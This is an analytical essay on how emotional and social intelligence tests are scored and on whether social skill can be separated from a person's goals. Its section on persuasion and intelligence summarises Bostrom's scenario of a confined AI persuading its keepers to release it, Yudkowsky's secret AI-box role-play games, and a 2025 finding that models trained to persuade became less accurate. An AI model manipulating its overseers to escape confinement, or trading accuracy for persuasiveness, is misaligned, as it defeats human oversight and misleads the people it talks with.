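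*What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* describes how the original MSCEIT, used before the 2025 edition, also asked about emotions in abstract pictures. An abstract picture has no feelings, so answers can be scored only against what its maker intended or how viewers respond. *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence* (2024), an introduction to a journal's special issue, reports that training in emotion perception improved people's reading of faces but not of pictures. It also reports that researchers still disagree about which materials and scoring procedures to use, more than thirty years after Salovey and Mayer's proposal.

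### Marking by majority

Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (1999), in *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence*, presented the team's first broad test, the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS). They gave its 12 tasks to 503 adults and 229 adolescents. They scored it mainly by consensus, so that each answer earned the proportion of the sample that chose it. If 56 per cent of the sample saw a moderate amount of happiness in a face, anyone who gave that answer earned 0.56. They reasoned that emotional expressions have evolved, so people in general should be able to read them.

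The table shows how invented answers about the woman with the forced smile would score under three rules. The experts are 21 psychologists who answer separately. For the last column, the examiners ask the woman herself, and she says she felt no happiness.

| Answer: how much happiness | Score from the public's answers | Score from the experts' answers | Score from the woman's report |
|---|---|---|---|
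| None | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Slight | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who recognises that the smile is forced and answers "none" scores 0.04 under the public's key, less than someone who sees strong happiness. The experts spot the forced smile somewhat more often than the public, but most of them miss it too, so "moderate" also scores highest under their key.

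Under consensus scoring, the most common answer to each question earns the most marks, so the highest possible score goes to someone who always gives that answer. The test can't reward anyone for judging better than the majority, and it can't contain a question that most people get wrong. If examiners had marked a physics test this way when most people believed that heavier objects fall faster, someone who correctly rejected that belief would have lost marks.

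Questions also carry unequal weight. If five answers attract 20 per cent each, everybody earns 0.20 and the question does not distinguish between them. If 90 per cent choose one answer, the few who choose another lose at least 0.8. Much of the difference between people's totals therefore comes from unusual answers to easy questions. This fits a complaint from 2001 that the team's testing was fairly precise for low scorers but much less precise for the most skilled people. Consensus scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the MSCEIT 2 dropped it and still measures low scorers more precisely.

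Wilhelm notes that people do substantially better when they retake an ordinary intelligence test with the same problems, but when people retook the MEIS, their scores fell on nine of the twelve tasks and stayed level on the other three. They may have been bored, or some may have reconsidered and moved away from the obvious answer, which lowers their scores under consensus scoring even when the new answer is better.

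### The exchange of 2001

The psychologists Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews tested the MEIS in 2001 and scored it with two keys, one based on general consensus and the other on the judgement of experts, who were two of the test's own developers. The general factors from the two sets of scores correlated only .26. If both keys identified correct answers, people who did well under one should have done well under the other. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews argued that at least one key had to be dropped. They also suggested that a test with a consensus key might measure conformity, and pointed out that a writer who finds a new way to express a feeling may be emotionally intelligent precisely because he does not conform.

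The test's developers, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied in the same journal issue with *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001). They disputed the .26 correlation between the two keys, which came from a further statistical transformation of the scores. Before that step, the keys correlated .48 overall, with correlations of .02 for perceiving emotions and between .43 and .78 for the other three areas. The developers also conceded that two people were too few to represent expert opinion.

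Twenty-one members of the International Society for Research on Emotions answered every question on the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, and each answer received a score equal to the share of these experts who chose it. More than 2,000 people's answers were then marked with this key and with one based on the share of test-takers who chose each answer, and the two sets of scores correlated .98.

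On conformity, they distinguished convergent thinking, which is finding the correct answer, from conventional thinking, which is being unable to see past the usual one. A reader who understands a passage usually agrees with other competent readers about what it means, and we don't usually call that conformity. An original artist also needs to know how people ordinarily feel. In their example, a composer rarely creates by playing consistently off key, and a writer who misjudges how readers will react to a character will rarely move them.

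The reply is right that original expression depends on knowing common reactions. If the function being tested is predicting how an audience will respond, the audience's consensus is the correct standard, and a good novelist should score high. The defence of consensus scoring is much weaker for questions about one particular person. Competent readers of a passage agree because they have understood it, and someone can check their reading against the text. Agreement that the woman is moderately happy shows convergent thinking only if she is in fact moderately happy.

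The developers also pointed out that IQ tests depend on expert judgement. For the vocabulary and comprehension parts of a standard adult IQ test, two people coded each response, settled their differences and decided how many points each kind of answer deserved. The comparison is fair, although scorers of a vocabulary test can consult dictionaries. The developers conceded that knowledge of emotions has fewer such reference works, and said this caused much of the uncertainty about correct answers. They argued that if schools had to teach emotions as they teach chemistry, committees would produce an authoritative body of knowledge, which later research would correct.

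### What a correlation of .98 shows

The experts' key and the public's key rank people in almost the same order, but that doesn't mean that either key is correct.

Suppose the examiners had asked 21 people in the street instead of 21 researchers. If 56 per cent of the public see moderate happiness in a face, about 12 of the 21 would probably say so too, and usually between 9 and 14. Their key for that question would be much like the public's, and over 141 questions most of the accidental differences would cancel out. The two sets of scores would therefore correlate very highly even if the 21 had no special knowledge. The correlation rose from .48 to .98 partly because the test was new, but probably also because there were 21 judges instead of two, and a larger group's answers vary less by chance. The experts may agree with the public because the public is right, or because they share its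 mistakes.

Closer agreement among experts than among the public would be better evidence of expertise. *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared the 21 experts with 2,112 members of the public and found closer agreement among the experts, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for perceiving emotions. On five of the test's eight tasks, however, the experts agreed no more closely than the public. There is little sign that the experts knew more than the public about managing feelings, though they may well have known more about faces.

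Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, make the most careful case for letting the majority determine the correct answers. They ask how anyone could have marked a vocabulary test in America before Noah Webster wrote his dictionary. Oxford professors would have been poor judges of "hickory" or "skunk", and might have rejected "flower garden" as a meaning of "bed". Surveying ordinary colonists would have been more sensible. They recommend the same method for subjects without recognised experts or reference works.

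Legree and colleagues also explain when consensus scoring should work. As people learn about a subject, their answers may become less scattered while the typical answer stays the same. In that case a large group of beginners is about as good as a few experts, because individual errors cancel out. But learning may also shift the typical answer. If people who know little about patients mostly mistake fear for anger, asking ten thousand of them only repeats the mistake. Legree and colleagues admit that they can't yet say which kinds of question follow which pattern, so their argument supports consensus scoring only where there is independent reason to think that errors cancel out.

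Some questions on emotional tests are about what words mean, such as which feelings combine to make contempt. The majority's answer to such a question can hardly be wrong, because the way people use a word determines its meaning. But the majority can be wrong about what a woman feels as she smiles, because her feeling does not depend on what others think it is. The 2001 results fit this distinction fairly well. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews found that agreement between the scoring keys was best on tasks about blends of emotions and how one emotion leads to another, which draw heavily on emotional vocabulary, and worst on perception tasks.

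In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics accepted that the two keys now agreed better but still found the scoring problematic. Wilhelm likewise holds that agreement between expert and consensus keys isn't enough to justify the scoring. *Trait and Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Impact on Sports Performance* later gave correlations of .89 to .99 between the two keys for the German version of the MSCEIT, but these have the same two possible explanations. The test's developers still defended the scoring in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012).

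### Asking the person, or applying a theory

Target scoring compares an answer with the report of the person whose emotion is being judged. It seems the obvious method for the forced smile, and researchers who study empathic accuracy use a similar one. They ask someone to infer what a conversation partner was thinking and feeling, then compare the inferences with what the partner says. Mayer's team tried target scoring but discarded it because individual targets can be idiosyncratic and few questions have a target to ask. A question about how frustration turns into anger, for example, concerns people in general.

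A frightened patient who jokes with his nurse may say that he feels fine, either because he is hiding his fear or because he doesn't recognise it. If the examiners accept his report as the correct answer, a nurse who sees his fear gets no marks, even though that is the skill they hoped to measure. Target scoring works best when the people being judged know their feelings and are willing to report them.

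Theory-based scoring takes the correct answers from a theory of how emotions arise. In 2008 Carolyn MacCann and Roberts, one of the 2001 critics, published a test of emotional understanding based on appraisal theory, according to which an emotion depends on how someone evaluates events. People feel fear when they judge that something threatens them, and anger when they judge that somebody has blocked a goal. A question can describe the evaluation, and the correct answer is the emotion the theory predicts.

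Scoring answers against a theory gives every question a definite answer and allows questions that most people get wrong, which consensus scoring cannot do. But the marks are only as accurate as the theory. Mayer and colleagues object that not everyone will accept any particular theory, and that psychological theories usually fit the evidence imperfectly. Someone who correctly predicts an exception to the theory would lose marks for it.

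Another approach is to score how complex an answer is instead of whether it is correct. The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which Wilhelm discusses, presents twenty short scenes and asks how the test-taker and another person would feel. Scorers place each response on one of five levels: bodily sensations, urges to act, single emotions, blends of emotions, and combinations of blends. "My stomach would hurt" is on the lowest level, and a description of both people's mixed feelings is on the highest. Complexity is easier to judge than truth, but a complex answer can be wrong. For example, a nurse who attributes guilt, envy and relief to a patient who is only thirsty would score well.

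### Eight experts and a manual

For the MSCEIT 2, the developers adopted an approach which their critics had proposed in 2001 as veridical scoring. Item writers based their questions on published research. Eight psychologists who had published on the subject, four women and four men from universities on four continents, then received a manual of 12 to 22 pages on the research for each area. They gave every possible answer to 159 questions full, partial or no credit, and discussed their disagreements. After a trial with 523 people, they discarded six questions that had no clear answer or had other faults.

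The rest of the cuts had little to do with correctness. The developers removed 42 more questions, mostly because the answers barely correlated with the rest of the test. They lost four to a coding error and dropped another 24 for reasons such as length, easiness and differences between demographic groups. This left 83 of the original 159.

They also withdrew the partial credit that the panel had allowed on the questions with short videos, and counted those answers as wrong, because the questions had turned out to be too easy. A stricter marker could defend this, but their reason was statistical. The final key is a little harsher on those questions than the experts thought the research justified.

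The developers selected a main sample of 2,700 people from the United States and 300 from Canada to match census figures. They had registered their standards for a good statistical fit before the analysis. A model with four correlated factors, one for each area, met those standards, while a model with a single factor behind all the answers did not. The four-factor model scored .934 on one measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and the minimum standard was .92. Estimated correlations between the four factors in the final test ranged from .52 to .91.

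Reliability was .88 for the whole test, .70 for perceiving emotions and .75 each for understanding and managing them. It was only .56 for the second area, which the new edition calls Connecting Emotions, and the developers warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from that score unless the differences are extreme. The overall score is also less precise for high scorers. On a scale where the average is 100, a score of 130 has a margin of about 15 points either way, compared with about 9 for a score of 85.

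Good fit and reliability do not show that the scoring key is right. A physics test that gave credit for saying that heavier objects fall faster could still consistently separate people who believed this from those who did not.

The old and new editions correlated .69 among 221 people who took both, after corrections for unreliability and for the group's narrow range of scores, so they share a little under half of their variance. Scores for understanding emotions correlated .93, but those for the second area correlated only .29. Because both the questions and the marking had changed, nobody can tell from these figures how much the old key had distorted the rankings.

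Mayer, Caruso and Salovey earn royalties from the test. The other five developers worked for MHS during all or much of the project, and MHS paid for the research and its publication. They reported unflattering results, including the failure of the one-factor model and the weakness of Connecting Emotions, so the figures don't seem promotional. But the data are not openly available, because publishing them could help people cheat. This is normal for commercial tests, but it means outside researchers can't easily check whether the answer to a particular question is correct, which critics have disputed for a quarter of a century.

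### Leaving out contested questions

If experts can't agree on the answer to a question, leaving the question out seems to solve the problem. The function being tested is then answering questions about emotions that research has settled, which a functional definition permits. Other exams, such as those in mathematics, also leave out unsolved questions, and nobody thinks this makes their answers doubtful.

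The method improves on consensus scoring because someone who disagrees with the key can cite a study, not just another survey. But agreement among eight people who have read the same manual and discussed their differences is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately. The agreed answer also depends on the research available at the time. The developers' 2001 article imagines a question about why Billy beat up Bobby. Early theories of bullying suggested that bullies are unhappy with themselves, while later research suggested that they tend to have high self-esteem. A panel with an older manual would have marked the second answer wrong. Medical examinations share this weakness, so it isn't a reason to reject the method, but it means that "correct" here refers to the best current opinion.

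It is less clear how much the omissions narrowed the function. The panel discarded only six questions, perhaps because the experts could settle nearly everything, or perhaps because the item writers, who worked from published research, had avoided contested matters from the start. The larger cut, which removed 42 questions, tended to keep those that people were more likely to get right if they did well on the rest of the test. A question that only a few very perceptive people can answer might survive this cut, but only if those people also do well on the other questions.

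Limiting a mathematics exam to questions with settled answers does little harm, because the skills that solve textbook problems are also useful for new ones. The same limit would be equally harmless in a test of emotional intelligence if people who do well on settled emotional questions also do well on unsettled ones. The special issue's introduction gives some reasons to doubt this. Many tests of emotion perception use strong, typical expressions, whereas people's expressions in daily life are usually fainter and depend on context. Accuracy about a particular person's thoughts and feelings also seems to vary greatly with who that person is and whether the perceiver wants to understand them.

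One way to find out would be to give nurses the MSCEIT 2 and see whether those with higher scores read real patients more accurately, judged by what the patients say about their feelings later, when they have less reason to hide them. A strong correlation would show that the omitted questions hardly matter. If the correlation were weak, the test would still have correct answers, but "emotional intelligence" would be too broad a name for what it measures. The developers also say that it is largely unknown how well the test works outside countries like the United States and Canada, which is another reason for a narrower name.

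## Whose goals decide success in social life

Even if experts could settle every question about what people feel and how they will react, an examiner would still struggle to say who deals with people best, because two people who read a situation equally well may want different things from it.

### Two buyers and one seller

The seller will accept as little as 5,000, and either of two buyers would pay up to 6,000. The seller gains the price minus 5,000 and the buyer gains 6,000 minus the price, so their gains add up to 1,000 at any price they agree on, and haggling only changes how they divide it.

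Buyer A notices that the seller is tired and wants to get home, lets the silences drag on, and pays 5,100. The seller resents it and never deals with A again. Buyer B notices the same tiredness, pays 5,500, and gets four more deals on the same terms over the following years.

| Standard of success | Buyer A | Buyer B | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain in the first deal | 900 | 500 | A |
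| Own gain over time | 900 | 2,500 | B |
| The pair's joint gain in the first deal | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| The pair's joint gain over time | 1,000 | 5,000 | B |

Both buyers would get full marks on a test that asked how the seller felt or what was the lowest price he would accept. An examiner can use research on emotions to work out what the seller felt, but not to decide which row of the table to use.

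Even the row for own gain over time depends on where the buyers live. If A can find a new seller for every van, which is easier in a large city than in a village where sellers talk to one another, five deals at 5,100 earn A 4,500, compared with B's 2,500. A and the five sellers would then gain 5,000 in total, the same as B and the one seller, so joint gain would no longer separate the two buyers. Anyone who still thinks B handled people better must be relying on another standard, such as how fairly the buyer and seller share the gains.

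B also couldn't have known that four more deals would follow. If each deal has a fixed chance, p, of leading to another, B's expected total is 500 / (1 − p), which exceeds A's 900 when p is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A buyer leaving town tomorrow would do worse by copying B than by copying A.

The MSCEIT 2 avoids this difficulty in its questions about managing emotions by stating the result each answer should achieve. A test-taker asked which remark would best calm a crying friend can pick the right one even if he would rather win the argument in that situation. The questions can be marked only because the test's developers have chosen the goal.

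### Definitions that choose a goal

Definitions of social intelligence often include a goal too, sometimes through a single word. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, Thorndike (1920) defined it as the ability to understand and manage people, but also to act "wisely in human relations". Both buyers understood the seller, and A arguably managed him better. "Wisely" seems to favour B, since few people would call it wise to press a tired man for the last 400.

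Thorndike's examples suggest the opposite. On the next page he writes that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a "confidence man", and also as a parish priest or school principal if he had "certain accessory traits". Thorndike apparently does not require these traits for success as a confidence man. He also lists honesty among the qualities whose relation to intelligence psychologists could now study, which would make little sense if intelligence already included honesty.

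Aristotle had separated these two ideas long before. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls the ability to achieve whatever goal one sets cleverness, which is admirable if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. Thorndike's "manage" resembles cleverness and his "wisely" resembles practical wisdom, so people who cite the same sentence may mean different abilities.

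Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, collected later definitions that would rank the buyers differently. Moss and Hunt's 1927 definition, "the ability to get along with others", would rank B higher. Weinstein's 1969 definition, the ability to manipulate other people's responses, would rank A higher. Wedeck's 1947 definition requires only correct judgement of feelings, moods and motives, so it would rank them equally.

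Definitions of emotional intelligence have shifted in a similar way. Mayer and Salovey's best-known definition, reproduced in *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy*, ends with the ability to regulate emotions "to promote emotional and intellectual growth". It doesn't specify whose growth, but it does exclude some purposes, such as steadying one's nerves to lie more smoothly. By 2000, Mayer, Salovey and Caruso wrote only of regulating emotion "in the self and others" (quoted in Kang, Day and Meara, 2005, in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*), which no longer excludes that purpose. Kang and colleagues describe regulating another person's emotion as choosing a strategy (such as calming talk), watching whether it works, and switching if it fails to meet one's goal. That goal belongs to the person doing the calming.

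Some psychologists have concluded that social intelligence can't be a pure ability. According to Weis and Süß, Martin Ford argued in 1994 that nobody should measure it without considering the demands of the situation, social values and the person's own aims. Weis and Süß reply that mood, motivation and peers' values also affect how people use academic intelligence, yet nobody concludes that academic intelligence is not an ability. They want to separate the ability from the aims, and they warn researchers against including manipulative attitudes in measures of social intelligence.

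Their proposal works well for understanding people, remembering them and noticing what they do, since people with different goals can be equally good at these things. A priest and a swindler can both be good at remembering names. The proposal works less well for managing people, because an examiner can't say how well someone managed a conversation without saying what the conversation was for.

### Emotional skill and mistreatment

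If emotional skill is separate from aims, it should help people pursue their aims, whether kind or ruthless. Côté, DeCelles, McCarthy and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, tested this for emotion-regulation knowledge, which is knowing how best to change an emotion so that a situation turns out well.

In the first study, participants answered questions about how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, a measure of what psychologists call moral identity. They then played a game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, in which each player chose how many points to take from a common pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, and this link was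 stronger among participants who knew more about regulating emotions.

The second study concerned Machiavellianism, a tendency to distrust other people and use them for one's own ends. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble" and reported whether they had done things such as publicly embarrassing someone at work. Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?*, report that the study had 252 participants, with an average age of 39, and measured emotional skill with the MSCEIT. Machiavellian participants reported treating their colleagues worse, and again the link was stronger among those with greater emotional skill.

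A table of invented scores for mistreating colleagues shows what this kind of result means.

| | Little emotional skill | Much emotional skill |
|---|---|---|
| Low Machiavellianism | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| High Machiavellianism | 2.4 | 2.9 |

If all four groups are the same size, the average is 2.2 in both columns, so skill alone does not predict mistreatment. But Machiavellianism makes a difference of 0.4 among the less skilled and 1.4 among the more skilled. In the real study, Davis and Nichols report no direct link between skill and mistreatment in their text but a negative one in their table. Either way, skilled people did not behave worse on average.

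Stéphane Côté concluded that "Emotional intelligence is not character". Hughes and Evans interpreted the results the same way, arguing that ability raises performance and personality determines its direction.

The second study is weaker evidence about manipulation than its fame suggests, because participants reported their own misconduct and the questions measured harm rather than success. Embarrassing a colleague in public, for example, makes an enemy and seldom helps the person who does it. A skilled manipulator might score low on such a questionnaire because his colleagues would be grateful for how he treated them. The study links skill to worse treatment of others among Machiavellian people, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted.

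Skilled Machiavellians also seem less common than the image of the charming schemer implies. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of −.31 between Machiavellianism and scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence. The two therefore share about 10 per cent of their variance, and schemers tend to be less skilled. A few studies have found positive links, according to *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad*, but these involve particular traits in the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and often a single part of emotional intelligence, such as regulating emotions.

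Other studies have found patterns similar to the one Côté and colleagues reported, but for different traits. In *Is there a ‘‘dark intelligence’’?*, Nagler, Reiter and colleagues tested 594 people and found that narcissism and psychopathy changed the link between emotional skill and manipulating others. In *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, which compared Germany and China, the people who reported the most manipulation were good at reading emotions from people's eyes and also high in one of these traits, narcissism for German women and psychopathy for German men. The study explored several traits in several groups, which makes a chance pattern more likely.

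Much of the remaining research uses questionnaires in which people rate their own emotional intelligence, but these ratings are a poor measure of skill. Davis and Nichols discuss a study of 100 people in which those with high ratings faked emotions more convincingly and for longer. In another, of 116 people, those with high ratings were overconfident about spotting liars and more moved by the deceivers, so high self-ratings may be as common among victims of deception as among deceivers. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which covers 5,687 participants, reports a tiny correlation of .10 between self-rated emotional abilities and manipulation, and an also tiny −.16 between self-rated emotional traits and making other people feel worse. Davis and Nichols's review can't show how common harm is, because they left out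 14 studies that reported no significant harmful effect.

People can also use emotional skill to quiet their own conscience. *Emotional intelligence buffers the effect of physiological arousal on dishonesty* describes an experiment in which participants could cheat to avoid losing money. It suggests that emotional intelligence can make wrongdoing easier by reducing the tension between people's moral beliefs and their self-interest. A nurse who has made a mistake with a drug may calm her guilt and report nothing. Whether she has managed her emotions well depends on whether the goal was to feel better or to keep her patients safe.

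### Whether a skilled swindler is socially intelligent

Suppose a man wins the trust of lonely widows and then takes their savings. He notices which of them has quarrelled with her children, and he knows when to telephone and when to stay away. If the function of social intelligence is to get what one wants from people, he performs it very well.

Anyone who refuses to call this social intelligence has to explain how he differs from an undercover police officer who wins a gang's trust with the same attention and the same sort of lies. An observer who saw only the conversations might be unable to tell which of the two was the criminal. If she is socially intelligent and he is not, the difference lies in their motives or in whether the people they deceive deserve it. A functional definition can take account of whether those people deserve it by including the effects on others in its standard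 of success. But it can't take account of motives and still ignore what goes on inside the person.

The best argument for not counting a swindler of widows as socially intelligent is that "dealing with people" implies some regard for them, as medicine implies a regard for health. A doctor who poisons patients without leaving a trace knows a lot of medicine, but no one would say that he treats them well. This is a fair point about the function that defines social intelligence, and anyone who accepts it can include the widows' interests in the definition. Changing the definition doesn't make the swindler any worse at understanding people, though. The least misleading description is that he understands people very well and is good at managing them for his own ends, and that his defect is in those ends, as most people would say.

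### Social intelligence as a stock of knowledge

The psychologists Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom avoid choosing a single goal for everyone. In *Social Intelligence*, Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000) start from the dictionary, where "intelligence" can mean either the ability to learn and reason or a body of information, as in the Central Intelligence Agency. In 1987 they had redefined social intelligence in the second sense, as a person's knowledge about the social world.

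Grigorenko, in *Intelligence, Social*, divides this fund of knowledge into two parts. Declarative knowledge includes concepts, such as what a shy person is like, and memories of particular events. Procedural knowledge consists of rules and skills, such as how to work out why a friend is angry or decide whether to trust a stranger. People draw on both for what Cantor and Kihlstrom call life tasks, such as making friends in a new town or caring for an ageing parent, which they may set themselves or have imposed on them.

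On this view, we can call a person's social intelligence high or low only from that person's own standpoint. One nurse may know who decides promotions and what flatters them, while another knows which of her elderly patients hate to be hurried. If the first wants to run the hospital and the second wants a peaceful ward, each has the knowledge she needs, and an examiner should not rank them. The same reasoning applies to the two van buyers. Sternberg also defined successful intelligence in terms of a person's own goals, but he still set out to test and compare people.

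Judging people by their own goals means they can no longer be compared, and comparison was the main reason for defining intelligence by function. A hospital with one vacancy and two applicants needs a ranking, and it will have to use its own goals to get one. People can also be poor judges of how their own lives are going. A man who has driven away all his friends may believe that he is dealing with them very well, and it is hard to correct him using a standard that rests on his own view.

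Social knowledge also isn't quite the same as social performance. Kang and colleagues point out that someone may understand feelings and social situations in detail and still fail to change a strategy that isn't working. Cantor and Kihlstrom's definition therefore describes the knowledge a person can draw on, and is better suited to advising people than to hiring them. It still has supporters, and the handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2019) defends it against the view that social intelligence is something like an IQ.

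### Tact in different places

Social knowledge is partly knowledge of local custom. In Iran, a shopkeeper may at first refuse payment out of courtesy, and a tactful customer insists on paying. A foreigner who thanks him and leaves with the goods has made a bad mistake, even if he understood every word. Weis and Süß accept that any test of social knowledge depends on cultural values and standards. They describe one test that asked people to spot breaches of etiquette in drawings, and its correct answers would almost certainly differ between Tehran and Chicago.

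Customs of this kind change how people are polite but not their goal. The Iranian customer and the American one both want to show respect, and researchers can find out how people do that in each country. A separate test for each country would then have right answers.

People sometimes disagree about the goal itself. In 1995 the physician Leslie Blackhall and colleagues reported the views of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles on whether a patient should be told that he has a cancer that has spread. They found that 88 per cent of African Americans and 87 per cent of European Americans thought he should, against 65 per cent of Mexican Americans and 47 per cent of Korean Americans. Many of those who said no wanted the family to carry the burden instead. A nurse who words the bad news perfectly has done well in the eyes of people who want the patient told, but others would think she shouldn't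 have told him. Nearly half of the Korean Americans favoured telling the patient, so a nurse who went by ethnicity alone would often be wrong, and would do better to ask the patient early on how much he wants to know.

A person's success with others can also depend on who the others are. In 1998 Jeanne Brett and Tetsushi Okumura compared negotiations among Americans, among Japanese, and between the two. The deal had several parts, so good bargaining could increase the total as well as divide it, unlike the haggling over the van. Mixed pairs reached lower joint gains than pairs from one country. Negotiators who do well at home can therefore do worse abroad without having lost any ability, and a score for tact is incomplete without a description of the people they were dealing with.

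### Persuasion as a product of intelligence

Writers on the risks of AI usually judge social success by the agent's own goals, and they often treat persuasion as a product of intelligence. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky mocks people who say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, since charisma also comes from the brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that a sufficiently capable machine might have, and suggests that a confined machine could use it to persuade its keepers to let it out. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so on his view a swindler's greed is no reason to call him less intelligent.

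Yudkowsky tried out the confinement story in 2002 by playing the machine in typed conversations with volunteers who were sure that nothing could persuade them to release it. He reported winning the first two games, and then one of three more played for higher stakes. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what persuaded the volunteers who gave in. The games show that some people give in despite their confidence, while others hold out.

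The claim that persuasion is a product of intelligence can mean two things. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, persuading people is part of it by definition, and so is swindling them successfully. The claim can also mean that a system with enough general ability will become extraordinarily persuasive. Bostrom's scenario depends on this second meaning, which no definition can establish.

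One reason for doubt is that persuaders learn from people, which takes time. Thorndike thought that social intelligence needed human beings to respond to, and "face, voice, gesture, and mien as tools". However fast a machine thinks, it can't deduce what a stranger fears before the stranger gives some sign of it. But written records contain an enormous amount of human persuasion to learn from, and a chatbot with many users gets more practice in a day than a salesman does in a lifetime. The need for contact with people probably limits how quickly a machine could become persuasive more than how persuasive it could become.

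Another doubt is how far social success depends on general intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which pooled 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. People inclined to manipulate others are therefore no cleverer on average than anyone else, but this doesn't show which of them succeed. Experiments with language models measure success more directly. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it which tactics to use, increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, but also made its statements less accurate. This suggests that persuasion is largely a separate skill, though a very capable system might well learn it.

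Yudkowsky would answer that humans differ much less from one another than from chimpanzees, and that no chimpanzee could talk its way out of a cage. This comparison shows that human-style persuasion requires human-level intelligence. It is weaker evidence that much more intelligence would bring much more persuasive power, because the listener also limits what persuasion can achieve. Unlike a chess player, who must answer every move or lose, a keeper can stop reading or may need a colleague's signature to open the door.

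A persuader who does get past these limits also makes the standards of success unreliable. Suppose Buyer A convinces the seller that the van is nearly scrap, which lowers the seller's minimum price to 3,000, and then pays him 3,500. Measured against this new minimum, the seller gains 500 and the pair gains 3,000. Measured against his old minimum, he loses 1,500 and the joint gain is still 1,000. The seller is pleased with the deal and would tell an examiner that A treated him very fairly.

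## Whether test scores show separate emotional and social abilities

A persuasive salesman, a tactful nurse and a good judge of faces all do well with people. They might share one ability, each have a different one, or simply be clever people whose work involves others. A functional definition doesn't determine which of these is true, so psychologists have checked whether the same people do well on different tests.

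Suppose researchers give several hundred people a vocabulary test, a set of puzzles and three tests of tact. The table uses invented figures to show four patterns they might find.

| Average correlation among the tact tests | Average correlation of the tact tests with vocabulary and puzzles | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | .15 | The tact tests have little in common, so "tact" is not one ability |
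| .60 | .60 | The tact tests measure the same thing as vocabulary and puzzles |
| .60 | 0 | Tact is one ability, but perhaps not a kind of intelligence |
| .60 | .35 | Tact is one ability, related to the others but distinct from them |

Most psychologists would accept tact as a new intelligence only if they found the last pattern. A zero correlation with vocabulary and puzzles is the most debatable case. Kang and colleagues credit John Carroll with the standard that a new intelligence must correlate at least modestly with academic intelligence. All the established mental abilities do, and an ability that didn't would look more like a talent or a personality trait. The standard is partly a convention, though, and Gardner, who wanted autonomous intelligences, would have welcomed a correlation of zero.

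### Six criteria for a new broad ability

Joel Schneider, John Mayer and Daniel Newman turn this reasoning into a fuller test in *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*. They would add a broad ability to a scheme like the CHC model if it meets six criteria:

- researchers can describe the problems it solves clearly enough for separate teams to write their own tests of it
- performance tests can measure it, so it is not just a preference or a motive
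- it develops with age and correlates positively with known abilities
- tests of it that use different methods correlate more highly with each other than with tests of other things
- it predicts something important beyond what known abilities already predict
- it depends on particular parts of the brain that evolved because they helped people to survive and reproduce

The requirement to predict something guards against what Raymond Cattell called "bloated specifics", which are factors that predict nothing outside the tests that produced them. If a researcher writes five nearly identical tests of, say, matching dogs to their breeds, the scores will correlate highly and factor analysis will produce a "dog breed" factor. However, Schneider and colleagues don't expect a genuine ability to add much to what general intelligence predicts. Many accepted broad abilities explain only an additional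 2 to 6 per cent of the differences in an outcome once researchers have accounted for general intelligence. It would therefore be unfair to reject emotional intelligence just because it predicts less than IQ does.

The requirement of an evolved basis in the brain serves the same purpose as Gardner's evidence from brain damage. Schneider and colleagues use it to rule out skills such as using a computer, which is too recent for natural selection to have shaped. They think emotional intelligence easily meets the requirement, because our ancestors had to understand and predict the people around them. But a general ability could also have evolved to meet that need. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that humans became more intelligent overall to keep track of one another, which fits general intelligence at least as well as a separate social intelligence. They acknowledge that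 research linking particular emotional skills to particular brain regions is at an early stage.

### The George Washington test

The first widely used test of social intelligence came from George Washington University in 1926. In its shorter form, people chose a solution to a social problem, matched names to faces they had seen earlier, marked statements about human behaviour true or false, named the state of mind behind a remark, and picked the best ending for a joke. *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, in Scientific American, analysed the scores of 7,000 people.

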